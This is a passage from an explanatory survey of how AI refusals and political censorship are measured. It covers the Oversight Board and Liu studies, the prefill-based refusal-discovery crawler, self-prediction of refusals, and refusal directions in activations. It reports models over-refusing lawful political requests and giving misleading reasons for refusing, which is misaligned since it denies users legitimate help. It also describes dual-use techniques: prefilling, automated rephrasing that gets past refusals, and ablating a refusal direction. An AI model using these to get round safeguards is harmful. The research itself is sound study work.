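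Wenxiaoyan's answers were also short, and short answers leave out more information of every kind. The standard also excludes any fact that most models suppress. In English, the models agreed on a criminal accusation, or on credit for opposing a crime, for only 9 of the 57 figures born in China. Noels and colleagues acknowledge that when agreement is this rare, censorship is hard to distinguish from disagreement.

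A more recent study, *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026), comes from the Oversight Board, an independent body that reviews Meta's decisions about content on its platforms. In March 2026 the Board asked ten commercial models to criticise people in power in ten places. Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey actively enforce laws against criticising the authorities. Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States have no such laws or hardly enforce them.

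For each place, the Board picked four targets: a high office, a named leader, an institution and the government in general. Of its seven prompt templates, two asked for criticism, as a protest flyer or a satirical limerick, three asked for a yes-or-no opinion, and two asked for material that justified or satirised violence. With five repetitions of each prompt, the Board made 14,000 requests, of which 13,524 produced a usable response. It sent all the requests in English from Australia and switched off the cloud hosts' additional content filters.

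On average, the models refused 34% of the requests for flyers and limericks about the restrictive places and 14% of those about the permissive ones. The Oversight Board also fitted a statistical model that accounts for differences between the language models, the places and the targets. In this analysis, the odds of a refusal (the number of refusals for each answer) were 8.6 times as high for restrictive places. The 95% confidence interval runs from 2.75 to 27.1, so the size of the effect is very uncertain, as expected with only five places in each group.

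Opinion requests showed no such gap, with 41% refused in both groups, and the models turned down more than nine in ten requests about violence wherever they were set. The average for flyers and limericks also conceals large differences between models. These are the figures for eight of the ten:

| Model | Refusals, permissive places | Refusals, restrictive places |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | 0% |
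| Grok 4 Fast | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 23% | 24% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 30% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1% | 30% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 4% | 30% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 7% | 35% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 16% | 59% |

The Oversight Board says it cannot determine the cause. The pattern may come from the models' training data, be a side effect of safety training, or be a deliberate restriction. The results for Taiwan suggest that local speech laws are not the whole explanation. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which the Board calls Claude Sonnet 4 for short, refused 47.5% of the requests to criticize Taiwanese targets and 7.5% of those about the other four permissive places. Taiwan's disputed status may matter more than its laws, though the study did not test this. The Taiwanese figure comes from only eight prompts, each repeated five times.

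A model's explanation for a refusal may not match its behavior. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused all five requests for a flyer against Mohammed bin Salman, the crown prince of Saudi Arabia, and in one refusal claimed that it could not make one about any specific political leader, yet it wrote all five flyers against Donald Trump and all five against King Charles III. Gemini 3 Pro refused every flyer against the king of Cambodia but wrote all five against President Erdogan of Turkey, so the models treated leaders differently even within the restrictive group, which the average does not show.

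The Oversight Board tested the models underlying chatbots, using its own system prompt, and says it did not try to reproduce what chatbot users experience. Tang's (2026) Associated Press report, *AI chatbots at risk of fueling government restrictions on online speech*, presents the Board's findings as the behaviour of Anthropic's chatbot. A chatbot with its own instructions and filters might refuse more or fewer of these requests.

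### Changing one thing at a time

Countries with strict speech laws differ from other countries in many ways, so the Oversight Board's comparison doesn't show which difference the models respond to. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, tried to narrow this down by changing one feature of a request and keeping the rest the same. They tested four American models, four Chinese models and two small models with public weights, one from each country.

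In Liu and colleagues' prompts, an ordinary citizen asks for help with something lawful and peaceful. The prompts cover 18 policy topics, such as pensions or rules for online speech, and each topic varies in three ways. The setting is China, a foreign democracy or a fictional place, with only the names of the cities and the government changed. The citizen wants either to organise other people, for example for a petition or a strike, or to research and write something alone. The citizen also either supports or opposes the government's policy, which the researchers call the valence of the request. These features combine into 12 versions of each topic, or 216 prompts in total.

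The prompts about fictional places serve as a control, because a model that refused every request naming specific towns would refuse these prompts too. The next table gives the refusal rates in English.

| Models | Set in China | Set in a foreign democracy | Set in a fictional place | Organising others | Acting alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese (4) | 86.1% | 24.0% | 28.5% | 59.7% | 32.6% |
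| American (4) | 22.9% | 0.0% | 0.3% | 15.0% | 0.5% |
| Small, public weights (2) | 36.8% | 22.2% | 22.2% | 48.6% | 5.6% |

Changing the setting of a request from a foreign democracy to China raised the Chinese models' refusal rate by 62 percentage points. In one example, Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6 gave a citizen a practical framework for organising a petition in a Canadian city. When the same request named Chinese cities, the model declined to help and pointed to official channels.

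In the Chinese models, refusals depended more on whether the citizen wanted to organise others than on whether the request opposed the government. The models refused 23.6% of requests that supported the government when the citizen acted alone, and 53.7% when the citizen wanted to organise others. For requests that opposed the government, the rates were 41.7% and 65.7%. On average, organising raised refusals by 27 points, and changing support to opposition raised them by 15. To check whether the models simply avoid organising people, Liu and colleagues added 12 prompts about apolitical activities such as a charity book drive. Organising raised refusals of these prompts by only 8 points.

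This pattern resembles earlier findings about Chinese social media, where censors tolerated much criticism but removed posts that might bring people together to act. But the models also refused 42% of the requests in which someone acting alone opposed the government. When Liu and colleagues asked the models to classify the requests instead of helping with them, three of the four Chinese models correctly recognised 95.2% of the solitary criticism as not mobilising anyone, so an inability to see the difference does not explain their refusals. The fourth, ByteDance's Doubao, refused some of the classification tasks, all of them about organising political action in China.

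The design shows that the setting changes whether a model refuses, but not why. Organising a strike is more dangerous in Shenzhen than in Chicago, and a model trained to protect its users might refuse for that reason. The American models also refused far more often when the setting was China, even though no Chinese regulator directly shaped their training. For the Chinese models, legal pressure on the developer is a plausible cause, since Chinese rules require providers to restrict politically threatening content, but Liu and colleagues do not claim to have shown this.

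### Comparing models by country of origin

It is tempting to conclude from such results that Chinese models censor politics and American ones do not. Pan and Xu (2026), whom Liu and colleagues cite, did find that models from China refused politically sensitive requests more often. But a generally cautious model refuses a lot of political requests along with everything else. To test for something specifically political, Liu and colleagues used another set of prompts, in which 58 harmful political requests, such as help with rigging an election, stood against 58 harmful non-political ones of similar severity. They then calculated a difference between differences:

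(political − non-political refusal rate, Chinese models) − (political − non-political refusal rate, American models)

The result was a gap of 18.4 percentage points, but with only eight models compared, this is weak evidence of political caution in the Chinese models. Liu and colleagues calculated the gap for each of the 70 ways to divide the eight models into two groups of four. About 24% of the divisions gave a gap at least as large as the real one (p = 0.243), so a difference of this size could easily arise even if the country of origin had nothing to do with it.

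The choice of models affected the gap just as much. Leaving out GPT-4o reduced it to 16.8 points, and leaving out both GPT-4o and Gemini, the two most permissive American models, brought it to −0.9 points. Counting the small Qwen model as Chinese made the gap 13.1 points.

The table from the Oversight Board's study supports the same conclusion. Llama 4 Maverick and Gemini 3 Pro, both American, refused as many requests about restrictive places as DeepSeek-R1, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused far more than either DeepSeek model. In the study of political figures, too, DeepSeek and Qwen seemed to protect Chinese figures by refusing, while Wenxiaoyan, also made in China, did not.

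The difference between the two groups was much larger on the citizens' lawful requests. Even in foreign settings, the Chinese models refused 24% of them and the American models none. But each group had only four models, and the effect of a company's country can't be separated from the effects of its training data, safety methods and legal advice. The evidence for the effect of moving a request to China is stronger, because each model is compared only with itself, which cancels out its general caution. That comparison supports a claim about how the tested models treat China, but not about every model made there.

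### What a fixed set cannot find

Counting refusals misses differences in the answers that models do give. The Oversight Board found no difference between restrictive and permissive places in how often models declined to give an opinion, but models were more likely to say that there were no good reasons to protest against a restrictive government than against a permissive one. Of the 232 responses that said there were no good reasons, 133 mentioned risk in their reasoning, so many of them may reflect concern for the user more than approval of the government. DeepSeek-V3 took the Chinese authorities' side in all 60 of its opinions about them.

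The language of the prompts can have a similar effect. When Liu and colleagues repeated their experiment with the Chinese models in Chinese, organising others still raised refusals by 29 points, but the effect of setting a request in China fell by 42 points. This was partly because the models often deflected instead of refusing outright, for example by sending the user to official channels or hedging until little help was left. Deflections made up 23% of the political answers in Chinese and 2% in English. Counting them as refusals restored some of the lost effect. A tester who worked only in English would have missed most of this behaviour, and one who counted only outright refusals would have mistaken it for willingness to answer.

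Most fixed sets also record only the response to the first request. In a separate test, Liu and colleagues used an automated search to rephrase harmful political requests that the Chinese models had refused in English, and obtained the content in 74.5% of cases. Across all the models, a high refusal rate on the original wording did not predict whether the refusals would hold when the requests were rephrased. The researchers call these results preliminary, but the results do show that a fixed set measures how a model reacts to one wording, and that its score is weak evidence of whether a determined person could get the content.

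The most basic limit of a fixed test is that it covers only the topics on its list. SpeechMap reports that it has neglected some topics, and that these gaps became apparent only as the project ran. Better sampling or a better judge cannot reveal refusals on a topic that nobody thought to include. Even a model that its developer has deliberately "decensored" can pass a fixed test and still refuse subjects that the test leaves out.

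## Finding refused topics that nobody listed in advance

Noels and colleagues needed a list of names to find which political figures a model declined to describe. In *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models*, Rager, Wendler and colleagues (2025) start without a list. They coined the term refusal discovery for this task, which includes finding refusals that a model's developer never intended.

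The obvious way to find these topics is to ask the model, though its answer may not match what it refuses in practice. Rager and colleagues wrote more than two dozen questions of the kind "What won't you help with?" and used them as a baseline. A model usually answers such questions, but it generates the answer like any other text, so it may repeat general phrases about safety and leave out an entire subject.

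The Iterated Prefill Crawler moves from one refused topic to related ones. The idea comes from web crawlers, the programs that search engines use to collect pages by following links from one page to the next.

### How the crawler works

The crawler prefills the model's response with the opening of a list of things to avoid, so the model is more likely to continue the list than to apologize. If the model writes a chain of thought, the crawler puts the opening there.

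A list produced in this way proves little, because the tester's words pushed the model towards it. The model may well list topics that it would discuss without hesitation. The crawler therefore tests every item separately, without prefilling, in a cycle of four steps:

1. It picks a seed at random from its collection, which at the start contains only the phrase "a sensitive topic". It asks the model about the seed, prefills the response and keeps the first ten terms that the model lists. Longer lists tend to repeat themselves.
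2. It removes terms that it already has.
3. It tells the model to write six requests for help with each new term, then sends those requests to the model. If the model refuses to write or to fulfil at least half of them, the term counts as refused.
4. It adds the refused terms to the collection of seeds and starts again.

The second step is hard because a model can describe one topic in many ways. The crawler translates Chinese terms into English, cleans up the text and compares embeddings, which are vectors that place texts with similar meanings close together. Rager and colleagues chose the cut-off for "too similar" using 154 pairs of terms they had labelled by hand, but no single cut-off worked well, because two unrelated phrases that are equally abstract can be closer together than a topic and a specific example of it. Translation also adds errors. In the published list for Meta's Llama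 3.3 70B, the Chinese term for Trojan malware was translated as "horse", which makes it look as if the model refuses to give information about horses.

When the crawl ends, a language model groups the remaining near-duplicates into topics. To rank the topics by sensitivity, the crawler repeatedly prompts the tested model to pick the more forbidden of two topics. It converts the results into Elo ratings, which are also used to rank chess players. A win against a highly rated topic counts for more. Rager and colleagues checked how much the ranking depended on which pairs the crawler drew. They used Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and 0 when they are unrelated. Counting wins gave a tau of 0.694, and Elo ratings with an equal number of comparisons per topic gave 0.816. Without ties, a tau of 0.816 means that two runs put about 91% of the pairs in the same order.

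The ranking is fairly consistent, but it is based on which topic the model picks when asked, so the topics near the top may not be the ones it refuses most often. To find out, a tester would have to send many more requests about each topic.

### What six requests can establish

Six requests per term are few, and the rule that half of them must fail gives some misleading results. Suppose a model refuses 30% of requests on a topic. The chance of no refusals in six tries is 0.7 to the sixth power, or 11.8%. The chance of exactly one is 30.3%, and the chance of exactly two is 32.4%. That leaves a chance of about 26% that the model refuses three or more and the topic goes on the list. The same calculation for other rates gives this table:

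| Share of requests on the topic that the model refuses | Chance that the crawler counts the topic as refused |
|---|---|
| 10% | 2% |
| 30% | 26% |
| 50% | 66% |
| 70% | 93% |
| 90% | over 99% |

The crawler is reliable for topics that a model nearly always or almost never refuses. For topics in between, whether the crawler lists them depends a lot on chance. If a crawl tests 100 terms that the model refuses 30% of the time, it will list about 26 of them. It will also miss about a third of the topics that the model refuses half the time. With 20 requests per term and the same rule, it would list only about 5 of the 100 terms, but testing would take more than three times as many requests.

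Near-duplicates make false entries more likely. The crawler groups terms into topics only after testing them, so a topic that appears under five slightly different names has five chances to pass the test. If the true refusal rate is 30%, at least one of the five names has a 77% chance of passing.

These figures assume that the six requests are independent. If the model writes six nearly identical requests, they are closer to one test than to six.

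The model under test also writes its own test questions, so different models answer different questions. For a term such as "weapons", one model may write a question about museum collections and another may write one about building a gun. A difference between two crawls may come from the questions as much as from the models' willingness to answer. To compare models, a tester should write a fixed set of prompts about the topics found in the crawl.

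### A test against a known list

To measure how much a crawl finds, Rager and colleagues needed a model whose refused topics were public. They chose Tulu-3-8B, a small model from the Allen Institute for AI, which published the data it used for safety training. The data comes partly from CoCoNot and the WildGuard training set, and it covers 36 topics in ten categories. Some topics are dangerous, such as fraud or violence. Others concern the form of a request, such as a question with a false premise or a request for the model to describe a dream.

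The crawler had a budget of 1,000 prompts. The paper's abstract says it found 31 of the 36 topics, but the results by category add up to 30. The stated recall, the share of the known topics that the crawler found, is 0.83, which also matches 30 topics; 31 would give 0.86. The direct questions found 28 topics with fewer prompts, and the paper gives their recall as 0.77.

The two topics that only the crawler found were subjective questions and requests for kinds of output that the model can't produce. Both methods missed the same six topics: limits on style and length, questions that nobody can answer, and four kinds of request that treat the model as a person. All six concern how someone asks rather than what they ask about. An early version of the crawler missed more topics of this kind because it put each term into a simple question, such as what the model thinks of it. That works for fraud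 but not for "incomplete requests", because a question about incomplete requests is itself complete. Having the model write its own requests solved most of this problem.

A difference of two topics is too small to show that the crawler is better, and Rager and colleagues call the two methods comparable on Tulu-3. The known list contains what the developers trained the model to refuse, but training does not always work. If Tulu-3 gives recommendations despite its training, a crawler that correctly leaves recommendations off its list still lowers its recall. Recall also doesn't measure false entries. An extra topic on the crawler's list could be a mistake, or it could be a real refusal that the model generalised from its training. Finding such refusals was one reason for building the crawler.

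### Topics that DeepSeek-R1 leaves out

Rager and colleagues ran the crawler on DeepSeek-R1-70B, a version of Llama 3.3 70B that DeepSeek, a Chinese company, fine-tuned on the output of its much larger reasoning model R1. When they asked the model directly what it refuses, it listed topics such as fraud, weapons and medical advice. The crawler found political topics that the direct questions did not reveal, including Taiwan, Tibet, Xinjiang, human rights, protests, the Covid-19 pandemic, and China's political system.

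Llama 3.3 showed no such pattern, and neither did Claude Haiku 3.5, a small Anthropic model that the crawler also tested. DeepSeek made DeepSeek-R1-70B by fine-tuning Llama 3.3, so the political refusals very probably came from that fine-tuning. The comparison can't show whether anyone at DeepSeek chose these topics for this model or whether the model learned to refuse them by imitating R1. The models differed much less on illegal activities.

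This result is a stronger argument for the crawler than the two extra topics on Tulu-3. A tester using only direct questions would have concluded that DeepSeek-R1-70B had ordinary restrictions and would have missed a whole area of refused topics. But the comparison isn't quite even, because the direct questions printed in the paper are in English, while most of the crawler's published terms for this model are in Chinese, and the crawler writes Chinese requests for Chinese terms. Language may explain some of the gap, since Liu and colleagues found that Chinese models behave differently in Chinese.

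The raw list also needs cleaning up before use. Its first entries include "Chairman Xi Jinping" and the Russian invasion of Ukraine, but also "any possible problems". Another entry is a stock apology for not yet having learned to answer the question. The model apparently produced this in place of a list item, and the crawler then tested it as a topic and recorded it as refused.

The position of the prefilled words also matters. Rager and colleagues compared five positions on another reasoning model, and prefilling at the start of the chain of thought found the most categories of sensitive topics, 16 of 17, missing only historical events in China. When a model's training data is secret, nobody knows how many topics there are to find, so a crawl can show that the model refuses certain topics but not that the list is complete.

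### Empty chains of thought

While reading the refusals of DeepSeek-R1-70B, Rager and colleagues noticed that the model often closed its chain of thought immediately after opening it, then wrote a short apology. They call this thought suppression. They tested whether an empty chain of thought indicates a refusal, using 300 responses from the crawl, balanced between refusals and answers. The chain of thought was empty in 96% of the refusals, but only 60% of the responses with an empty chain of thought were refusals.

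If the set had 150 of each kind, these rates mean that about 144 refusals and 96 answers had empty chains of thought. That is nearly two thirds of the answers. Some of these answers were harmless and no longer than three sentences. Others were long and followed the official positions of the Chinese Communist Party, which Rager and colleagues take as a sign that the model had memorised them. A full chain of thought almost rules out a refusal in this model, so a tester can use an empty one to pick out responses worth reading, but the tester still needs a judge to tell refusals from answers.

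Rager and colleagues also tested whether skipping the reasoning causes the refusal. They forced an empty chain of thought on 100 harmless questions that the model normally answers, about things like tides, sourdough bread and bicycle maintenance, and the model refused three. This suggests that the empty chain of thought has only a small effect by itself, at least on harmless topics. The topic probably leads to both the missing reasoning and the refusal.

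The paper also offers a measurement that seems to support a larger effect. It uses logits, the raw scores that a model gives each possible next token before it converts them into probabilities. Rager and colleagues compared the logits of "Sorry", a common first word of this model's refusals, and "Okay", which served as a reference. They took the difference between the two at the point where the answer begins, once after an empty chain of thought and once after a normal one, and divided the first difference by the second:

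S = (logit of "Sorry" − logit of "Okay", empty) / (logit of "Sorry" − logit of "Okay", normal)

The result was 3.43, give or take 1.21. According to the paper, any value above 1 means that an empty chain of thought makes refusal more likely, but this is true only if both differences are positive. If the normal difference is 2 and the difference with an empty chain of thought is 6.86, the ratio is 3.43, and the odds of "Sorry" against "Okay" rise from about 7 to 1 to about 950 to 1. If the differences are −2 and −6.86, the ratio is still 3.43, but the odds of "Sorry" fall from about 1 to 7 to about 1 to 950.

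Rager and colleagues do not report whether the differences are positive or negative. Negative differences are quite possible, because the model normally answers all these questions and is unlikely to start with "Sorry", but they are not certain, because "Okay" may be an unusual first word too. Subtracting one difference from the other would have avoided the problem, since a positive result would always mean a shift towards "Sorry". Without the signs, the ratio doesn't support the causal claim, and the three refusals in 100 are better evidence.

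### A "decensored" model that still refused

In early 2025, the search company Perplexity released R1-1776, a version of DeepSeek's R1 that it had fine-tuned to answer questions about topics censored in China. Perplexity's own fixed test had found no political censorship. Rager and colleagues ran the crawler on the 70-billion-parameter version and found refusals on ten groups of politically sensitive topics, including Taiwan, human rights and China's political system.

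The version Rager and colleagues had crawled was quantized: its weights were stored in 8 bits each instead of the original 16. Quantization reduces the memory and computing power a model needs, but rounds every weight slightly. When they checked the 16-bit version, it refused none of the ten. Asked to explain Tiananmen Square in 1989, the 8-bit version produced an empty chain of thought and an apology, while the 16-bit version described the protests and the crackdown.

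Developers expect quantization to reduce a model's accuracy a little, but not to change which topics it will discuss. Perplexity's fine-tuning may have changed many weights only slightly, so that rounding cancelled enough of these changes to bring back the old behaviour. Rager and colleagues did not test this explanation. They cite other research in which quantization changed a model's behaviour, but one model is not enough to show how often this happens.

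A Perplexity engineer confirmed that the company's public API was running the quantized version, so paying customers were getting refusals that the company thought it had removed. Perplexity had fixed this by 8 April 2025.

Rager and colleagues report that Perplexity tested the 16-bit version during development and then deployed the 8-bit one. A fixed test with a question about Tiananmen Square would probably have caught the problem if Perplexity had run it on the deployed version, although the researchers present the case as an example of what a crawler can find and a fixed test can't. The crawler did show how many topics were affected, and it found them without anyone having to guess that they would involve China.

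### Where the crawler still works

The method has limits that better engineering won't remove. Rager and colleagues point out that it finds only what the model can put into words. If a model always refuses a topic but never names it as forbidden, the topic never enters the crawl. The crawler also can't tell whether a developer trained a refusal on purpose. It looks only for refusals, so a topic that the model evades in the ways *Refusal Steering* describes, such as changing the subject, can pass all six tests.

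Access is a more immediate problem. In 2025, Rager and colleagues wrote that Claude's API allowed prefilling but that those of OpenAI, Gemini and Grok did not. Even then, according to Anthropic's developer guide *Prefill Claude's response*, prefilling worked only without extended thinking, Anthropic's name for a long chain of thought. Anthropic has since dropped prefilling from newer models, including Claude Opus 4.6, which launched in February 2026 (Anthropic, *Claude Platform release notes*, 2026). Rager and colleagues had crawled only one Claude model, Haiku 3.5. Anthropic retired it from its own API two weeks after the Opus 4.6 launch, though Amazon and Google continued to host it.

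Agno, a software company, told its customers in *Run Claude 4.6+ reliably across Anthropic, Bedrock, Vertex AI, and LiteLLM* (2026) that no Claude model from version 4.6 onwards accepts prefilling. The older models that accept it are becoming unavailable. Anthropic will retire Sonnet 4.5 on 30 November 2026, and it warned in October that code written for Haiku 4.5 that uses prefilling can fail on Haiku 5.5.

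Some other providers still offer prefilling. DeepSeek's *Chat Completions API* describes a trial feature that lets users write the start of the answer and, in thinking mode, the chain of thought as well. Huawei Cloud (2026) offers prefilling for DeepSeek-V3.2. SiliconFlow, which hosts many models with public weights, allows it for models that don't reason but not for the DeepSeek R1 series. LiteLLM's *Pre-fix Assistant Messages* lists Mistral among the companies that support it. Anyone who runs a model on their own hardware can prefill whatever they like. The crawler is therefore still useful for models with public weights, but testers can no longer use it on the leading closed models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic.

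For those models, a tester could keep the cycle and change its first step. Rager and colleagues expect that other ways of getting a model to list topics would work instead of prefilling, though they did not try any on a closed model. A second language model could also suggest topics related to each refused one, since testing them takes only ordinary requests. This would find topics that the tested model never names, but only if the second model suggests them. The nearest existing tools are investigator agents, which Li and colleagues at the research organisation Transluce trained to write prompts that bring out particular behaviours in another model. These agents search for many kinds of behaviour and do not try to map everything that a model refuses.

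The categories that Anthropic attaches to blocked requests, such as "cyber", are also a small source of information about its filters. In September 2026, Anthropic revealed three more, "bio", "frontier_llm" and "reasoning_extraction", when it changed its billing. It announced that it would again charge for refusals in these categories that come before any output, because it had measured few false alarms in them. Such refusals remain free in other categories, which suggests that Anthropic is less sure of those.

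The last two labels seem to refer to building advanced language models and extracting a model's hidden reasoning. Few testers would have put either on a list of harmful topics. But the labels cover only what the classifier blocks, and they don't show which requests in a category it blocks.

### Models that predict their own refusals

Models have difficulty naming refused topics without help, but recognising one may be easier. In *Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?*, Gondil (2026) asked four models whether they would refuse a given request, how confident they were, and how harmful the request was. He then sent each model the same request in a new conversation and compared the response with the prediction.

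Gondil used 300 requests on ten topics, such as weapons, fraud and self-harm, at five levels from clearly safe to clearly harmful. Each request also had two paraphrases, so there were 900 predictions per model. An automatic classifier sorted the responses into full refusal, partial refusal, partial compliance and full compliance, and the first two counted as refusals.

Accuracy alone can mislead here. A model that answers 90% of requests would be right 90% of the time if it always predicted an answer. Gondil therefore used d′ (pronounced "d prime"), a measure from signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study how well people tell a signal from noise. It combines two rates. The hit rate is the share of refused requests for which the model had predicted a refusal. The false alarm rate is the share of answered requests for which it had wrongly predicted one. Then

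d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

where z converts a share into a number of standard deviations on a normal curve. For a hit rate of 95%, z is 1.645, because 95% of a normal distribution is below that point. For a false alarm rate of 5%, z is −1.645. The difference is 3.29. A model that guesses has equal hit and false alarm rates, so its d′ is zero.

A second measure, the criterion, shows whether a model leans towards one prediction:

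c = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false alarm rate)]

In the example with 95% and 5%, the criterion is zero. A negative value means the model predicts refusal too often, and a positive value means it predicts refusal too rarely. The table gives Gondil's results. The last two columns cover requests near the refusal boundary, where the model sometimes refused and sometimes answered.

| Model | d′ | Criterion | Accuracy, all requests | Accuracy, mostly answered | Accuracy, mostly refused |
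|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.51 | −0.42 | 93.0% | 75.0% | 75.0% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.29 | −0.86 | 80.0% | 55.6% | 66.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3.25 | +0.33 | 95.7% | 77.8% | 78.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 2.40 | +0.18 | 88.9% | 66.0% | 69.1% |

All four models predicted their refusals far better than chance. Llama's d′ was almost the same as Claude Sonnet 4.5's, but its accuracy was nearly 16 points lower because it predicted too many refusals. Even for requests that it consistently answered, its predictions were right only 68.7% of the time. Llama's d′ and criterion imply that it wrongly predicted refusal for about 22% of the requests it answered, but 68.7% accuracy implies about 31%, so its true d′ may be lower than 3.29.

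The predictions were much worse near the boundary, where Gondil reports that d′ fell by 40% to 75%. For GPT-5.2, it fell from 1.78 on safe requests to 0.51 on requests that the model mostly answered. With no bias towards either prediction, a d′ of 0.51 corresponds to a hit rate of 60% and a false alarm rate of 40%.

The size of this drop is doubtful, because each request came in only three wordings. Gondil counts a request as safe if the model refused it less than 20% of the time, which with three responses means never. Without refusals there is no hit rate, so d′ can't be calculated without some adjustment. The accuracy figures are easier to interpret. For each request in the "mostly answered" group, the model answered two wordings and refused one, so always predicting an answer would be right 67% of the time. GPT-5.2 did no better than that, Llama did worse, and the Claude models did somewhat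 better.

The three wordings also undermine Gondil's conclusion that models are rarely undecided. He based it on finding almost no requests that a model refused 40% to 60% of the time. But three responses can only give rates of 0%, 33%, 67% or 100%, so few requests could have fallen in that range. Larsen, who repeated each prompt 20 times, found many prompts with mixed results.

Errors were most common among requests that Gondil had rated "likely harmful". Claude Sonnet 4 was wrong about 20.7% of these, compared with 9.0% of the requests he had rated "borderline". The "borderline" requests were easy to predict because models refused only 0.3% of them, whereas they refused 57% of the "likely harmful" ones. The boundary between answered and refused requests was one step further along the scale than the person who wrote the requests had expected.

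A model's measured accuracy at predicting its own refusals also depends on what counts as a refusal. GPT-5.2 and the Claude models often decline part of a request and help with the rest. If such a model predicts a refusal and then gives a partial one, the prediction is correct only if partial refusals count. Counting only full refusals changed the accuracy of these three models by 15 to 32 points, with GPT-5.2 falling from 88.9% to 56.8%. Llama, which tends either to refuse completely or to answer, hardly changed, and its 79.7% was then well above GPT-5.2's score. Because the definition of refusal can reverse the ranking, the ranking is not a good basis for claims about which developer's model has more self-knowledge.

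The results also do not show that the models introspect. Many of the requests were plainly harmless or plainly harmful, so another model or a person might predict the responses just as well from the wording. Gondil does not report such a comparison.

Confidence ratings are the most useful part of the method for a tester, at least for some models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave its highest confidence for 85% of requests, and its predictions for those requests were right 98.3% of the time. Gondil suggests trusting these predictions and passing the rest to a person. With Llama, the same rule would give only 76.3% accuracy, and 80% of GPT-5.2's errors came with the highest confidence, so a tester has to check a model's ratings against its behaviour before relying on them.

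Self-prediction needs no prefilling, so it works through any API, but someone still has to supply the requests. It also saves little, because asking for a prediction takes one query, the same as sending the request. It could help sort many candidate topics without making the model write harmful text. It is unknown whether it would have worked on DeepSeek-R1-70B. None of Gondil's ten topics was political, and politics was the area DeepSeek's model left out when Rager and colleagues asked what it refuses.

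## Reading the refusal decision from a model's activations

A model's prediction of its own refusals is generated text and can be wrong. A tester who has the weights can instead read the activations the model computes while processing the request, before the first word of the response. Refused and answered requests produce different activations, and the tester can find the difference by averaging the activations for each group and subtracting one average from the other.

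### Measuring a refusal direction

The tester needs one group of requests that the model refuses and one that it answers. The tester runs them all through the model and saves each request's activation at the same layer and token, usually the last token before the response. In Qwen2.5 7B, a model from Alibaba, this activation is a list of 3,584 numbers. The tester then averages each group and subtracts:

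r = average activation of refused requests − average activation of answered requests

Researchers call this vector a difference in means. It points from the typical answered request to the typical refused one, which makes it a refusal direction. To score a new request with activation h, the tester projects h onto this direction:

score = (h · r) / |r|

The dot means multiplying each number in h by the matching number in r and adding the products, and |r| is the length of r.

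The arithmetic is the same for activations with only two numbers. Suppose the refused requests average (3, 1) and the answered ones average (1, 1). Subtracting the second average from the first gives (2, 0), and dividing by its length of 2 gives the direction (1, 0). A new request at (2.6, 4) scores 2.6 × 1 + 4 × 0 = 2.6. The two averages score 3 and 1, so their midpoint is 2. The new request scores higher than 2, so the tester predicts a refusal.

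The new request's second number is 4, far from the average of 1, but it doesn't affect the score because both groups have the same average for that number. An activation can therefore be unlike any in either group and still get a clear prediction.

In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) applied the subtraction, already an established technique, to refusals in 13 chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. For each model, they used 128 harmful instructions from public test sets and 128 harmless ones from Alpaca, a collection of everyday instructions. They computed the difference between the two sets' mean activations at every layer and at several tokens of the chat template, the fixed text that marks where the user's message ends and the response begins. They then kept the difference vector that best controlled refusals on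 a separate set of 32 harmful and 32 harmless instructions.

Arditi and colleagues grouped requests by whether they were harmful, not by whether the models refused them. The two groupings largely coincided, because the models refused nearly all the harmful instructions and answered most of the harmless ones, but it remains unclear what the direction represents. They use "refusal direction" to describe what the vector does, and acknowledge that it might stand for harm or danger, or for nothing with a simple name.

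### Adding the direction to a harmless request

A score that rises with refusals may not measure what causes them. The harmful instructions may also differ from the harmless ones in length, grammar or vocabulary, and the difference in means includes those differences too. To test whether the direction affects refusals, a researcher has to change the activation while keeping the request the same, which is called steering.

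Arditi and colleagues added the vector to each model's activations while it processed harmless instructions, and the models began to refuse them. Google's Gemma 7B listed three benefits of yoga when asked, but with the vector added, it refused on the grounds that yoga "can be dangerous and potentially harmful". The request was the same, so the vector must have caused the refusal. The models also refused far fewer harmful requests when the researchers removed the vector's direction from their activations, which suggests that ordinary refusals depend on it. People can misuse this finding to disable refusals in models with public weights.

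One objection is that any large disturbance might make the model refuse. Goel, Shimgekar and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Risk and Refusal* by also adding a random vector of the same length. They added the vectors at half strength to two models, Microsoft's Phi-4-mini and Llama 3.1 8B, using 100 harmless instructions.

| Change to the activations | Phi-4-mini, refused | Llama 3.1 8B, refused |
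|---|---|---|
| None | 2% | 1% |
| Refusal direction | 72% | 10% |
| Random direction | 4% | 0% |

The 72% figure may include garbled responses, because Goel and colleagues counted refusals by matching phrases, and garbled text can contain an apology. In that test, 45% of Phi-4-mini's responses were degenerate, meaning that they were very repetitive or contained too few real words. But even if every degenerate response was counted as a refusal, 27% of all responses were still coherent refusals, far more than the random vector produced.

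Llama's responses were hardly ever garbled, but adding the refusal direction at half strength had a small effect. The effect was larger at three quarters of full strength in a second test, which used social media posts from people who disclosed suicidal thoughts or self-harm. With instructions that clinicians had helped to write, Llama refused to engage with at most 0.5% of the posts. Adding the refusal direction raised this to between 23% and 70%, depending on the collection of posts, while adding a random vector left it at 1.5% or less.

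Steering may change only how a response begins. Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, studied questions that small models cannot answer, which they either decline or answer with something made up. Pushing the activations of Qwen3-1.7B along a refusal direction made every response open like a refusal, but only about a third ended up as refusals, and the rest went back to giving an answer. Supplying the opening directly (prefilling), without changing the activations, produced the same share of refusals. For this model, steering seems to do little more than prefilling. A researcher who checks only the first word after steering can greatly overestimate its effect.

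### Harmfulness and refusal at different tokens

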